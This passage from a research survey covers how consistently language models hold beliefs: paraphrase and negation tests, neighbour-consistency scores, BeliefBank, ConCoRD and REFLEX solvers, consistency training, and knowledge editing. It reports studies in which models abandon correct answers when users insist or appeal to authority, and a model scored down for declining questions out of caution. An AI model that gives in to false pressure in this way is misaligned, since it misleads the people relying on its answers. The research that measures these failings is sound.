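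Gu and Chen see this as excessive caution. Some of it might instead be a stricter reading of the questions. In modern logic, "all dragons breathe fire" does not imply that some dragons do, because there may be no dragons. Either way, a model that declines to answer one version of a question has not contradicted its answer to another, but its score drops as much as if it had.

CRTBench measures reasoning more than belief. Many of its questions supply their own premises, so the right answer depends on the text of the question rather than on the model's beliefs about the world. For example, a model has no prior belief about whether the ground described in a question is wet. Kassner and colleagues' test requires a believer to get the implications right only as far as its reasoning ability allows, and CRTBench is useful mainly for measuring that ability. GPT-5.4-mini often fails to draw contrapositives,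 so if it fails to draw one about vipers, the cause may be that general weakness rather than a missing belief about vipers.

### Neighbouring facts and pressure to change an answer

Xu and colleagues, who had shown that misleading context can overturn answers a model always gave, wanted to know which answers would hold up. They suspected that an answer is more stable if the model also knows the facts around it. To test this, they took 2,000 facts and gave each about eight neighbours, which were prerequisites, implications or facts on a related theme. They then defined a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB):

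NCB = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is the fraction of times the model answers the main question correctly when asked repeatedly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same fractions for the question's m neighbours. A model that always gets the main question and seven of its eight neighbours right, but gets the eighth right only one time in ten, scores 0.75. If it never gets the eighth right, it scores zero, because the formula multiplies the fractions together.

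The researchers then tested four models on questions that each model had always answered correctly, again adding misleading context such as wrong answers from other supposed agents. For one Qwen3 model, accuracy fell by 17.6% on the 35% of questions with the highest NCB and by 28.8% on the 35% with the lowest. For a version that reasons before answering, the falls were 11.3% and 22.6%. When six agents agreed on a wrong answer, a single dissenter who gave the right one helped the model considerably, as one does for people in conformity experiments.

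These results support the idea that well-connected answers are more stable. But many of the neighbours are not consequences of the main fact, and the score measures whether answers are correct, not whether they are compatible with each other. A model with a coherent but false view of a subject would score badly. NCB is therefore closer to a measure of how much a model knows about a subject, and it is unsurprising that a model is harder to mislead about a subject it knows well.

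In a later experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer to a question whatever text came before it. On 100 newly learned facts, the model averaged 60.6% accuracy under pressure, compared with 33.4% for the next best training method. A model may therefore become stable partly by learning to ignore its context, so stability alone does not show that its beliefs are connected.

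A model that answers a question correctly in two wordings may still abandon its answer under pressure. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, kept only the questions a model answered correctly in both wordings. They then contradicted the model up to four times, more insistently each time and finally with an appeal to authority. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, answered 313 of 1,500 questions correctly in both wordings, then adopted the false answer on 300 of those 313. A larger model, Qwen 3.5 9B, gave way on 55% of the questions it had answered correctly in both wordings.

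When Dutta and colleagues asked Llama the question again in a new conversation, it answered correctly in 267 of the 300 cases, compared with only 24 in the old conversation. Those two prompts also differed in wording, but a smaller comparison with identical wording gave a similar result. Llama answered correctly in 42 of 46 cases after the researchers removed the earlier argument, and in 16 of 46 with it still there. A conversation does not alter a model's weights, so the model had not lost the fact.

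By contrast, one DeepSeek model gave in on 62 questions and then answered all 62 correctly in the same conversation. Across the larger models tested through online services, starting a new conversation did not generally help.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, though a person might also reasonably change their mind on these subjects. An examiner therefore has to decide whether to attribute a belief to the model or to the model in a particular conversation.

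### Consistency without a right answer

Most of these batteries measure knowledge along with consistency, because a model that knows more facts will contradict itself less. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoid this by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. They then test whether the model's belief stays the same as the conversation goes on, a little like asking someone to think of any number and checking that their later answers fit it.

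Size alone did not make models more consistent on this test. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the same models also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that keeping a belief and appearing consistent on the surface are not necessarily linked. This gives some support to separating the two halves of the belief test from skill at logic.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also avoid scoring answers as right or wrong. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need testing for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (where players try to work out who has a secret role), and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

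The researchers then asked whether one number per case, z, could account for all 16 responses. They interpret z as the model's credence, for example that the patient has kidney disease. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The numbers a and b belong to the question and stay fixed across all cases, while z belongs to the case and stays fixed across all questions. This stops the formula from fitting just any set of answers. The researchers estimated z from some of the responses to a case and used it to predict the rest.

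This method can show that answers that look opposed are consistent with a single credence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of kidney disease. If it is told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, it should order the test, because testing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of disease, p, satisfies 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. If it is told to test only above 50%, it should not order the test.

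For the most capable models, predictions from a single credence ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. They also held for framings of the decision that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. If we judge by whether attributing beliefs predicts behaviour, as Dennett does, this is some of the best evidence so far that capable models have beliefs, at least about cases like these.

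### Models that favour one answer

A model that answers yes to every question is perfectly consistent across paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues included a similar baseline, which always picks the most common answer for a relation. It scored 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy. BERT-base moved towards this extreme when they trained it only for consistency, which rose from 58.2% to 80.8% while its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

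A milder bias also inflates the score. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, regardless of the question, two of its answers will match by chance in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the score with the agreement expected from the model's overall rate of yes answers.

Another control is to include questions whose correct answer is no. CRTBench does this by adding "not" to the base question, but a model may then fail because it handles negation badly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) avoids this problem by including questions without negation, some with the answer yes and some with the answer no. Marking these against an answer key still penalises a model whose beliefs are coherent but false. Testing pairs of incompatible claims avoids this, because a model that says yes to both "Is an eagle a bird?"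 and "Is an eagle a mammal?" is inconsistent regardless of the correct answers.

### Paraphrases that change the question

Some apparent contradictions come from flaws in the test set. Hagström and colleagues found that ParaRel listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of one games console, and that its answers for birthplaces included both Glasgow and Scotland. A model that answers "Glasgow" to one paraphrase and "Scotland" to another may be right both times, but exact matching counts the answers as inconsistent. Some templates also produced unnatural phrases, such as "died at Edinburgh", and models were less consistent on those. The researchers removed the duplicate facts and one whole relation.

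Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more strictly. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings and judge whether each asked for exactly the same information as the original question. A separate program then checked that the original and the rewording entailed each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs judged 92% to 98% of them to have the same meaning, depending on the dataset. Even so, some models had conflicting results across rewordings for up to 47% of the questions. Faulty paraphrases could inflate that figure, since one is enough to create a conflict, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

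Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question unchanged and put a neutral sentence before it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they say that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They then compare the model's answers with and without the extra sentence.

Across 16 models, stability under this test distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stability under paraphrase did. On a set of short arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stability score than a randomly chosen wrong one 91.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for paraphrases. On a set of high-school statistics questions, the figures were only 59.7% and 54.7%, where 50% is chance. The method leaves the question's wording unchanged, but researchers still have to check that the added sentence doesn't hint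 at the answer.

### Mistakes with negation

If a model names Madrid when asked for the capital of Spain and again when asked what is not the capital of Spain, its answers contradict each other, but its belief about Madrid probably hasn't changed. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) put questions like this to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which are newer than the models in the CRTBench study. When they added a negation to questions a model had answered correctly, it repeated its original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

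The six models with public weights repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. We would expect the opposite if the contradiction came from doubt. The firmly held answer seems to come out despite the "not". Counting each of these slips as a missing belief would therefore tend to overlook the beliefs that models hold most firmly.

One control is to test consequences without negation, as with the eagle that cannot be both a bird and a mammal. Another is to write the same denial in different ways. In the benchmark on probability operators, accuracy can change sharply depending on whether the denial is a prefix or the word "not", as in "unlikely" and "not likely". If a model's answers conflict under only one of these forms, the form is the more likely cause. Researchers can also supply invented facts in the prompt to test how well a model handles negation, and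 give its failures elsewhere less weight if it handles negation poorly.

### Answers worked out afresh

Consistent answers need not come from a stored belief. A model may work out the answer each time and get the same result because the problem is the same, as a calculator does with 7 × 8. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, every prompt contains the patient's details, so the model can judge the patient afresh 16 times and still appear to have a single settled credence.

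This may not matter if a standing belief is a set of dispositions, since a model that would reach the same answer under any wording has the right dispositions. It matters more for editing the belief, because the model may have no single stored answer to change.

The obvious control is to tell the model not to reason before it answers, but models do not always comply. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tests six models with several instructions not to reason. Under a strict version, 62% of responses to open-ended tasks still contained explicit reasoning, compared with 0.1% and 5.4% on the other two groups of tasks, so the control may work better for some sets of questions than for others. It also prevents only written reasoning, not whatever the network computes internally.

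Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other knowledge. If a model gives the same obscure birthday under every wording, it has probably stored that date, or at least consistently guesses it. For beliefs that a model could have inferred, Smolin and Wilder let the model reason for a while, then ran several copies from that point and compared their credences. They found that credences changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so the final answer may express a view that the model did not have at the start. Researchers can test more directly whether answers share a stored basis by editing one and checking whether the others change with it.

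## Systems that build a consistent set of beliefs around a model

Question batteries measure a model's contradictions but don't resolve them. Some researchers instead store the model's answers in an outside program that checks them for conflicts and changes answers to resolve them. Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, an early system of this kind, so that the combined system would have beliefs in a clearer sense than the model alone.

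### How BeliefBank works

Each entry in a belief bank consists of a sentence, a truth value and a weight between 0 and 1. The entry ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9) records that the model answered yes with a confidence of 0.9. An entry that marks "a poodle is a bird" as false counts as a belief that a poodle is not a bird.

Rules connect the sentences, and each rule also has a weight, the penalty for breaking it. For example, "if X is a dog, X has a tail" might have a weight of 0.8. Categories that exclude each other need a pair of rules, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish" and "if X is a fish, X is not a bird".

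A rule applies when the bank accepts its condition, and the bank violates the rule if it then rejects the conclusion. The score is

consistency = 1 − (violated rules / applicable rules)

If the bank marks "a poodle is a dog" as true but violates one of four rules about dogs, it scores 75% on those rules. This score measures entailment consistency, extended to rules about what a thing is not.

BeliefBank has two ways of raising the score. The first is a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that takes a list of weighted statements and marks each one true or false so that the total weight of the violated statements is as small as possible. The list includes both the rules and the model's own answers, which are weighted by confidence, so overturning a confident answer adds more to the total than overturning a less confident one. The researchers multiply the model's confidences by a factor, tuned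 on separate facts, that determines how easily the rules can overturn an answer.

The other is feedback, in which the system puts three earlier answers into the prompt before asking the model a new question. The model in the experiment wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt began with "Swallows are not fish". The system can choose the three answers at random from those about the same animal or plant, or it can use the rules to find the ones that would conflict most with a yes or no answer to the new question.

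### A worked example

Kassner and colleagues describe a case in which the model answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Nothing can be both a plant and a vertebrate, so the solver had to resolve the conflict.

In this example with invented weights, the model's confidence is 0.9 for "tree", 0.7 for "vertebrate" and 0.6 for "plant", and each rule has a weight of 0.8. One rule is that trees are plants. Two more are that plants are not vertebrates and that vertebrates are not plants. These two are contrapositives, so answers that break one also break the other, for a total penalty of 1.6.

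| Answers changed to "false" | Cost of changing answers | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Vertebrate | 0.7 | 0 | **0.7** |
| Plant | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Tree | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Plant and tree | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Plant and vertebrate | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Tree and vertebrate | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| All three | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

The solution with the lowest penalty gives up "vertebrate", even though the model was more confident of it than of "plant". The system keeps "plant" because it is connected to "tree". Without the "tree" answer, the penalty would be 0.6 for giving up "plant" and 0.7 for giving up "vertebrate", so the system would have concluded that a pine is a vertebrate and not a plant. In the real case, the solver also gave up "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have broken many other rules.

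### What the solver achieved

Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank with Macaw, a question-answering model based on T5-large. They took 2,612 rules from databases of everyday knowledge and word meanings, and checked the implications by hand. They then asked Macaw about 12,525 statements concerning 85 animals and plants, in ten batches, and updated the bank after each.

Most of the statements were false, so a program could get a high percentage right by always answering no. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of true statements that the system accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true. These were the scores after the last batch:

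| System | F1 | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With random earlier answers on the same subject | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| With relevant earlier answers | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With the solver and relevant earlier answers | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver produced most of the improvement. Macaw alone accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted the statement that a poodle is a bathroom. Much of the gain must therefore have come from removing false yes answers, and rules about mutually exclusive categories are well suited to this.

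The test's design also favours the solver. The researchers labelled by hand only the statements that did not follow from others, and used their rules to derive the correct answers for the rest. The answer key is therefore consistent with the rules that the solver enforces, so enforcing them tends to bring the model's answers closer to the key. The gain in F1 might have been smaller if people had checked every statement separately.

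Higher consistency did not always accompany higher accuracy. With the solver alone, consistency fell from 98.2% after the first batch to 96.0% after the last, while F1 rose from 72.3 to 85.8. The consistency score covers only consequences, not paraphrases.

### Coherent error

Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver changed this answer. Some of BeliefBank's rules go from a property to the kinds of thing that have it, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, or a cat, or...". Rats have tails and catch mice, and each of these facts weakly supported the claim that a rat is a cat. Together, they outweighed a strong rule against calling a rat a feline. To use invented numbers again, if that rule and Macaw's own answer had a combined weight of 1.2, five weak rules with a weight of 0.3 each would outweigh them.

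The solver adds up penalties as though each rule were independent evidence. But most animals that catch mice also have tails, so the second fact adds little to the first. Kassner and colleagues note that the results depend on the number of rules and the weight of each, even after automatic tuning.

This is a coherent error, meaning a false answer that fits well with the others. Here, enforcing coherence replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and someone who looked only at the total penalty would have counted the change as an improvement.

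Feedback can also spread errors. Without feedback, Macaw answered that a poodle is a dog. When the prompt included an earlier wrong answer, "A poodle is not a mammal", it gave the consistent but also wrong answer that a poodle is not a dog.

Corrections can spread in the same way. In a brief test, a person corrected the wrong beliefs in the bank after the first batch, about six on average. By the end, F1 and consistency were each two points higher than the corrections alone would explain. This suggests that a coherent system benefits from having some reliable answers, which coherence cannot supply.

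### Taking the rules from another model

People had to choose and check BeliefBank's rules, so it works only on subjects for which someone has prepared them. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) removes this limit with a system called ConCoRD. It uses a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

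ConCoRD collects one or more candidate answers to each question, along with the main model's probability for each answer. A small extra model turns each question and answer into a statement, and the inference model looks for entailments and contradictions between the statements. A MaxSAT solver then chooses the answers that best fit both the probabilities and these links. In one illustration, the main model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The inference model detects a contradiction, and the solver switches the second answer to Kabul, the main model's next choice.

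On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw-Large's F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. For a larger version of Macaw, F1 rose from 85.5 to 93.1 and consistency from 87.1% to 94.7%. Macaw-Large's starting F1 of 83.1 is well above the 69.3 in the BeliefBank experiment, although both used the same model. The difference may come from how the researchers posed the questions, so the two systems' final scores are not directly comparable.

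Mitchell and colleagues also ran their solver with BeliefBank's rules in place of the inference model's predictions. With Macaw-Large, these rules gave higher consistency (93.4%) but a lower F1 (86.2). The researchers suggest that detecting links and discarding the doubtful ones may work better than rigidly following rules fixed in advance.

ConCoRD also improved two models that answer questions about pictures, for example "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for the other. The share of pictures for which a model got every question right rose by about five or six percentage points.

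The solver corrected 723 of the larger Macaw's answers but introduced errors into 277 others, so more than a quarter of its changes were harmful.

### Having the model write its own rules

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, go a step further with REFLEX, in which the model supplies the rules as well as the answers. REFLEX builds a rule-based belief graph, a network of statements joined by logical rules. (Arrows in an edit-based belief graph have a different meaning, since they record how changing one answer changes another.)

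Suppose the question is what heating ice will do, and one option is that it will leave a puddle. REFLEX builds and uses the graph as follows:

1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. It has the model generate reasons that would make the statement true, such as "heating ice will cause the ice to melt" and "melting will result in a puddle".
3. It asks the model whether each reason is true and whether the reasons imply the statement.
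4. It repeats the process for the reasons themselves, and adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of each pair should be true.
5. A MaxSAT solver finds the cheapest set of changes, taking into account rules that favour choosing exactly one option.

In this case the model answered that both reasons were true and that they implied that heating ice would leave a puddle, but it also answered that the puddle statement was false. The solver changed that last answer to true, which is correct. The average graph had more than 350 nodes, so the process can find conflicts that a short set of questions would miss.

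The researchers tested REFLEX with Entailer on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Entailer is an 11-billion-parameter model that two of the researchers had helped develop to generate and check reasons like these.

| Question set | Consistency before (%) | Consistency after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
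| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

REFLEX improved consistency about as much as ConCoRD did, but accuracy hardly changed. One likely reason is that REFLEX has no outside source of knowledge. BeliefBank's rules were mostly true because people had checked them, whereas REFLEX's rules can contain the same mistakes as the answers they are supposed to correct.

For example, the solver changed one of Entailer's correct answers to a wrong one. Entailer had denied that river deltas are a type of reservoir that could always provide fresh water, but it firmly believed both that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model's rules can also be bad. One had the premises that some people don't mind not moving for an hour and that breathing is a kind of movement, and the conclusion that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

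Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. They attributed about 30% of the failures to the model's false beliefs, another 30% to missing rules, and about 10% to bad rules. In most of the remaining cases, the model had read a statement in an unexpected but valid way, or more than one option was defensible.

After solving the graph, REFLEX deletes any rules that still conflict with the answers, so what remains is consistent. The scores of about 96% evidently count violations before this step. Deleting a rule is reasonable if the rule is bad, but it also ensures that the explanation REFLEX gives a user always looks coherent, whether or not it is true.

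### Asking the model to repair its answers

In a more recent system, the solver flags conflicts and the model tries to fix them. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) give a model a set of premises, such as the details of a scheduling problem, followed by several related questions. For each question, the model must say whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it or leave it unknown.

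After each answer, a solver checks whether the premises and all the answers so far can be true together. If they cannot, the solver picks out a small group of answers that conflict, and the model proposes a revision. If two attempts fail, the system changes the latest answer to "unknown".

For DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of fully consistent question sets from 56% to 94% and the accuracy of individual answers from 80% to 85%. When the researchers instead asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose to 86%, but only 63% of the sets were consistent. Repeating a question can reduce random errors in its answer, but it doesn't make the answers to different questions agree.

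As with CRTBench, the facts come from the prompt, so this is more a test of reasoning than of belief.

### Training the model to be consistent

Another approach is to change the model's weights so that it no longer needs a solver. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, do this by penalising a model in training for giving probability to answers that break a rule. Suppose the rule is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. If the model gives probability p₁ to the condition and p₂ to the conclusion, the probability that the rule holds is

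1 − p₁(1 − p₂)

and the penalty is the negative logarithm of this number. The formula treats the two judgements as independent.

After training on facts about seven entities, Macaw-Large reached 99% consistency and an F1 of 96 on BeliefBank's 85 entities, compared with 91 on both measures for ConCoRD. Calanzone and colleagues think the model generalised so well because the training and test facts have similar meanings.

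Training a model to follow one kind of logical rule did not always make it follow others. A version of Llama 2 trained on implications alone respected 99% of the implications that applied to its answers, but it gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation only 1% of the time. Adding negation to the training raised that figure to 82%, while the score for implications fell to 76%. Measuring only one kind of consistency can therefore miss a nearly total failure of another kind.

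*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses coherence to produce training data. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of true and false labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. It also applies simple logical rules, for example that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, fixing contradictions as it goes. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

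This worked about as well as training on correct labels for maths problems and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, the most coherent labels appear to have been closer to the truth than to popular opinion, at least for Llama 3 70B, although a model could also have produced coherent labels by following what most people believe.

The method fails if the relevant concept is not already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked for the better poem in each pair without revealing the preference. The method did no better than guessing, since the model does not ordinarily judge poems by whether they mention the sun. So this kind of search finds a standard the model already tends to apply, which may not be the one the researchers want.

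*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why such methods can work. It proves that choosing the most coherent behaviour amounts to favouring behaviour with a short description, given the pretrained model's prior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) extends the idea beyond factual answers by training a model to make its explanations agree with its responses.

### Consistency through believing very little

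BeliefBank's score counts only the rules whose conditions the system accepts. A system that rejected every statement would accept no conditions, so it could not violate any rules. It would also have no positive beliefs about anything in the test.

Rejecting every statement would incur large penalties for changing the model's answers, but the solver can still remove conflicts with a smaller change. If the model's answers mark "a poodle is a dog" as true and several of its consequences as false, the solver can resolve all the conflicts by marking "a poodle is a dog" as false. Kassner and colleagues added the backward rules to discourage this. Under these rules, if the bank marks "a poodle has a tail" as true, it must also mark a poodle as one of the kinds of thing that have tails, or incur a penalty. Rejecting every statement still breaks no rules, but rejecting the categories while keeping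 the properties now adds a penalty. However, rules of this kind can also support the conclusion that a rat is a cat.

ConCoRD has the same tendency. It may reject a belief with many consequences if it labels even a few of them false, perhaps because the inference model wrongly detected a link. Mitchell and colleagues therefore changed the scoring to favour solutions in which a belief and its consequence are both true. For the larger Macaw model, this raised F1 from 88.6 to 93.1.

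Training can create the problem too. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the condition of a rule and 0.4 to the conclusion. By Calanzone and colleagues' formula, the rule holds with probability 0.46. Raising the conclusion to 0.9 increases this to 0.91, but lowering the condition to 0.1 increases it to 0.94, so the penalty alone would slightly favour disbelieving the condition. For their Llama models, the researchers prevented this by also requiring the condition to have its known truth value.

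Ordinary training on facts without rules shows how misleading a consistency score can be. Macaw learned to call nearly everything false, and its F1 fell from 81 to 3, but its consistency fell only from 83% to 72%. Under similar training, a Llama 2 model's consistency on implications rose from 45% to 76% while its F1 fell from 27 to 21. Counting how many statements a system accepts is therefore useful, as well as checking its accuracy.

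A model can also avoid conflict by answering "Unknown", which commits it to nothing. Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that DeepSeek-R1 answered "Unknown" 18% of the time both before and after they added checking and repair, so the improvement did not come from abstaining more often.

### Whose beliefs are they?

The solver changed the answer about the rat, but Macaw still answered that a rat is not a cat. Its weights had not changed, so someone who asked it the question outside BeliefBank would get the old answer. Kassner and colleagues accept this, and in both papers they attribute the consistent beliefs to the overall system. They make no claim about how the model inside REFLEX reasons.

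On Dennett's view, we can reasonably say that the combined system has beliefs if this helps us predict its behaviour. Someone who deals only with BeliefBank can predict its answers well by assuming that it believes what is in the bank. But the same assumption would often give wrong predictions about Macaw alone, whose consistency remained 72.5%. The higher score is therefore mainly evidence about the combined system.

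ConCoRD has an explicit setting, β, for how much weight the main model's preferences get relative to consistency between answers. It runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the system gives the main model's preferred answers, and at 0 it ignores those preferences and picks the candidate answers that fit together best. The best values were about 0.75 to 0.80 for BeliefBank's questions but 0.21 and 0.40 for the questions about pictures. There is no obvious value at which the answers stop being the main model's own.

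The feedback results are more informative about the model, because Macaw itself gives the new answer after receiving the reminders. Random reminders on the same subject left its consistency unchanged, while relevant ones raised it from 72.5% to 81.0%. So Macaw could use some of the connections between its answers, but the system first had to find them using rules that people had checked.

People may also need help making their beliefs consistent. Kassner and colleagues draw on earlier work in artificial intelligence which holds that a thinker has to construct a coherent set of beliefs by representing them explicitly and working out how they depend on each other. People often notice that two of their opinions conflict only when they write them down. If they then give one up, we regard the revised opinion as theirs, even though they needed to write things down to reach it. By analogy, a model's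 first answers might be like first impressions, and its considered beliefs might be the ones that remain after checking.

The analogy is weaker for BeliefBank than for some later systems. A person who changes their mind normally gives the new answer later without the paper, but Macaw's correction exists only in the bank. Most people also judge for themselves whether two opinions conflict, while Macaw relies on rules supplied from outside. The analogy fits REFLEX better on this second point because the model writes and checks its own rules, and Salla and colleagues' system goes further by letting the model propose its own revisions. Only the training methods change the model's answers when it is used alone. Kassner and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using REFLEX's corrections to update the model, which would be closer to a person changing their mind after reflection.

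Calanzone and colleagues also point out that a solver can make answers consistent within one run but not between runs. REFLEX builds a new graph for each question, so it could accept a statement for one question and reject it for the next. BeliefBank keeps its entries from one batch to the next, so the case that it has lasting beliefs is stronger, although the solver may still revise them as new answers arrive.

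## Experiments that change one answer and watch the others

Asking a model questions can show that its answers agree, but not whether they depend on each other. A model may answer that vipers are vertebrates and that vipers have brains because the second answer depends on the first, or because it learned the two sentences separately. Editing the model to change its first answer can distinguish these explanations, because the second answer should also change only if it depends on the first.

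### How to score an edit

In 2021, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues turned the demands on a good edit into a set of measures. In their viper example, where the edit makes a model accept a sentence it had wrongly rejected, the measures apply as follows:

| Statement | Relation to the edit | What a good edit does | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A viper is a vertebrate | The edited answer itself | Changes it to "true" | Success |
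| Vipers are vertebrates | Paraphrase | Makes it "true" | Success |
| A viper has a brain | Consequence | Makes it "true" | Success |
| A viper is venomous | Same subject, but independent | Leaves it alone | Retention |
| Chile is a country | Unrelated | Leaves it alone | Retention |

Evaluating an editor requires both measures. A model that answered "true" to everything after the edit would score perfectly on success here, and retention would be perfect if the model changed its answer only for one exact wording. Retention counts every changed answer as a loss, even if the old answer was wrong, so the researchers also recorded how each edit affected accuracy on other questions.

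They compared two editing methods, ordinary further training on the single example and a learned editor. The learned editor is a second network that adjusts the weight changes, and they trained it to do well on measures like these. The table shows the results, in percent, of correcting one wrong answer at a time. None of the datasets contained all five kinds of statement.

| Dataset | Method | Edited answer | Paraphrases | Consequences | Same-subject answers kept | Other answers kept |
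|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeapOfThought (the viper statements) | Ordinary training | 100 | – | 72.5 | – | 95.5 |
| | Learned editor | 100 | – | 75.5 | – | 94.9 |
| zsRE | Ordinary training | 99.4 | 94.4 | – | – | 74.7 |
| | Learned editor | 94.3 | 94.7 | – | – | 80.5 |
| Wikidata5m | Ordinary training | 98.1 | 68.8 | – | 41.5 | 58.6 |
| | Learned editor | 87.6 | 80.7 | – | 47.9 | 63.5 |

Changing the target answer was easy, but the other answers did not always change with it. The models answered 75.5% of the questions about consequences correctly after the edit, but they had already answered 58.3% correctly before it, while they still rejected the main statement. The edit therefore added only about 17 percentage points. The models scored higher, at 85.6%, on statements they had accepted without editing.

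Edits most often changed other answers about the same subject. On Wikidata5m, editing the model's answer about which award Mary Good won could easily change its answer about where she studied. Many of the changed answers were probably already wrong, since the model answered only about 10% of the Wikidata5m questions correctly. On zsRE, edits preserved about 96% of correct answers but only 75% of incorrect ones, and most of the incorrect ones that changed became other incorrect answers.

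Making several edits in a row did much more harm than making one. After ten edits on Wikidata5m, the best method had successfully changed only 58% of the target answers and preserved 7% of the answers about the same subjects. These were small models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. But developers need to make many edits to keep a model up to date, and testing one edit at a time can make a method look far better than it would be in use.

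### Creating a belief or revising one

An edit can revise a belief only if the model already had one. Hase and colleagues tested for this by comparing paraphrase consistency before and after each edit. On Wikidata5m, consistency after the edit was 77.1% for answers that had been completely inconsistent across paraphrases and 90.1% for those that had been fully consistent. On zsRE, it averaged about 95% after the edit, regardless of where it started.

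An answer's consistency before an edit was not related to the edit's success. The correlation was −0.03 on zsRE and 0.01 on Wikidata5m. The researchers had expected answers that were more like beliefs to be easier to edit.

An edit can create a consistent answer where the model had none, much as we can tell someone the birthday of a person they have never heard of. So a successful edit is not evidence that the model already had a belief. To find out whether it did, researchers have to test the model before they edit it.

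It is less clear whether the edit created a belief, because Wikidata5m tests only paraphrases, not consequences. The researchers also trained the Wikidata5m editor to change paraphrases along with the target. Without that training, its success on paraphrases fell from 81% to 64%, so it may partly have learned to change the answer to several wordings at once. This doesn't explain the zsRE result, where ordinary training on a single wording also changed 94% of the paraphrases.

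### Edit-based belief graphs

Researchers can also use an editor to map how a model's answers affect each other, without deciding in advance which ones should be related. Hase and colleagues did this with FEVER, a set of true and false claims such as "Tardigrades are also known as space bears". They edited the model's answer to one claim, recorded which other answers changed, undid the edit and moved on to the next claim. In their edit-based belief graph, an arrow from A to B means editing the answer to A changed the answer to B.

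The FEVER graph had 10,444 claims and 1.88 million arrows, or 1.7% of those possible, so the average edit changed about 180 other answers. The most disruptive 5% of edits on FEVER each made at least 211 correct answers wrong. A second graph, of 8,642 LeapOfThought statements, had 9.71 million arrows, or 13% of those possible.

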